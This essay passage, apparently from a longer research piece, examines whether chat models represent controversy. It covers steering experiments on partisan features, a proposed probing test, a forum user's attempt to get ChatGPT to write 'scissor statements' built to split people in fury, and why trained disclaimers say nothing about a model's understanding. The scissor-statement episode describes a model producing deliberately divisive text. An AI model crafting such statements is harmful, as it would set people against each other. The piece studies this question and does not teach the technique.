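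In a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the chat version with the base model. Pushing the base model along a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden led it to call federal diversity programmes "a joke". Given the same push, the chat version still described the programmes' purpose. Tam concludes that training for neutrality leaves partisan representations in place but cuts their connection to the text. That is probably too strong, since pushing the chat version along the full partisan direction did change what it wrote. Pushing along a single feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far. Training may have left the connection intact but made the model harder to push.

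Another of Tam's results raises doubts about whether the model's balanced style depends on recognising controversy. In the chat version, a feature associated with formal writing in numbered points contributed more than any other to the partisan score on 83 of 84 prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast and saving for retirement. If this feature helps to produce the balanced style, the model may be setting out options for abortion much as it does for breakfast, without first recognising that only abortion divides people. This is only suggestive, because Tam inferred what the feature represents from a sample of tweets.

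None of these experiments tests for a representation of whether a matter is disputed. To find one, researchers could train a probe on pairs of statements that share keywords but only one of which is disputed, such as "Abortion law varies by state" and "Abortion law should be the same in every state". They would need to check the probe on unfamiliar topics and in other languages, then remove the direction it found from the model. If the model then stopped hedging on disputed questions but answered everything else as before, that would be good evidence that it had been using a representation of disagreement.

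### Scissor statements

Predicting a dispute before it starts is the hardest of the four tests for a model that relies on association, because no one has written the arguments yet. An extreme case is a "scissor statement", a term from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander for a claim that seems obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. Each side is astonished, then furious, to learn that the other exists. In the story, people who see one for the first time assume that the program that wrote it is faulty, because they think nobody could disagree about it.

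A member of an online forum asked the free version of ChatGPT to write scissor statements, after confirming that it had information about the story. Readers were mostly unimpressed, and several pointed out that the statements just took a side in a well-known controversy and used provocative language. The member later spent an hour using the model to sharpen a single statement and reported little improvement. One reader attributed this to chat models' tendency to write generic text, whereas a scissor statement has to be specific.

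Picking a famous quarrel only requires having learned which topics are associated with anger. Writing a scissor statement requires working out what two groups each take for granted and finding a sentence on which those assumptions conflict. The attempt is therefore some evidence that this version of ChatGPT could pick famous quarrels but not write scissor statements. The evidence is weak because it comes from one person's informal trial of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. People would also find writing a scissor statement extremely hard.

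The readers' verdicts are also less conclusive than they seem. One reader was bored by a set of statements written for that forum because he already agreed with most of them. A working scissor statement would get that reaction from half its readers, so only a reader who found the statements obviously false could have shown that they worked.

A better test would ask people whether each statement is true and what share of others they think would agree with them. Suppose readers split evenly, but each expects 95 per cent of people to agree with them. Actual contention is 1, while the contention they expect is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.19, so the gap is 0.81. If readers split evenly on a statement about abortion and expect an even split, the gap is 0. A model that could write statements with a large gap would be predicting disagreement that its readers did not expect.

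Testing foresight does not require writing anything so inflammatory. Researchers could collect proposals, products and remarks from after a model's training data ends and ask it which ones caused an uproar. The set should include some that passed quietly but sound just as political, so that the model can't rely on keywords.

The episode also raises the question of whether caution carries over to new kinds of request. Some readers thought that helping people start fights was worse than other things ChatGPT would refuse to do, and took its compliance as a sign that training had taught it only to avoid particular subjects. Others thought that scissor statements were imaginary and the request harmless. ChatGPT might have complied for the same reason, so its compliance doesn't show that it failed to recognize a danger.

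### Disclaimers

Early versions of ChatGPT often said that, as a language model, they had no opinions or no understanding of a subject. These statements are not evidence either way about whether the models had opinions or understood the subject, because developers trained them to produce such sentences.

Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that a model understands, after it has issued a disclaimer, are

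odds beforehand × P(disclaimer if it understands) / P(disclaimer if it does not)

If training makes a model issue the disclaimer 95 per cent of the time whether or not it understands, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1. Someone who thought it 30 per cent likely that the model understands should still think so after seeing the disclaimer. The same holds if a developer has trained the model to claim that it understands.

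The wording of a disclaimer can hide whether a model's judgement is understanding or learned association. "It is not appropriate for me to discuss this" describes a policy, which a developer can make true by training the model to follow it. But "I have no understanding of this" is a claim about the model itself, and training the model to say it does not make it true or false. ChatGPT sometimes contradicted its own disclaimer, for example by giving its opinion of various ethnic groups while stating that it had none.

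A model's self-report is informative if it varies with what it describes. Checking this requires a measurement that does not come from the model's own words. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their own states with probe readings, after checking that pushing the model along each probe's direction changes its answers as expected. A model's statement that it lacks understanding is harder to check this way, because researchers would first have to agree on what a probe for understanding should detect.
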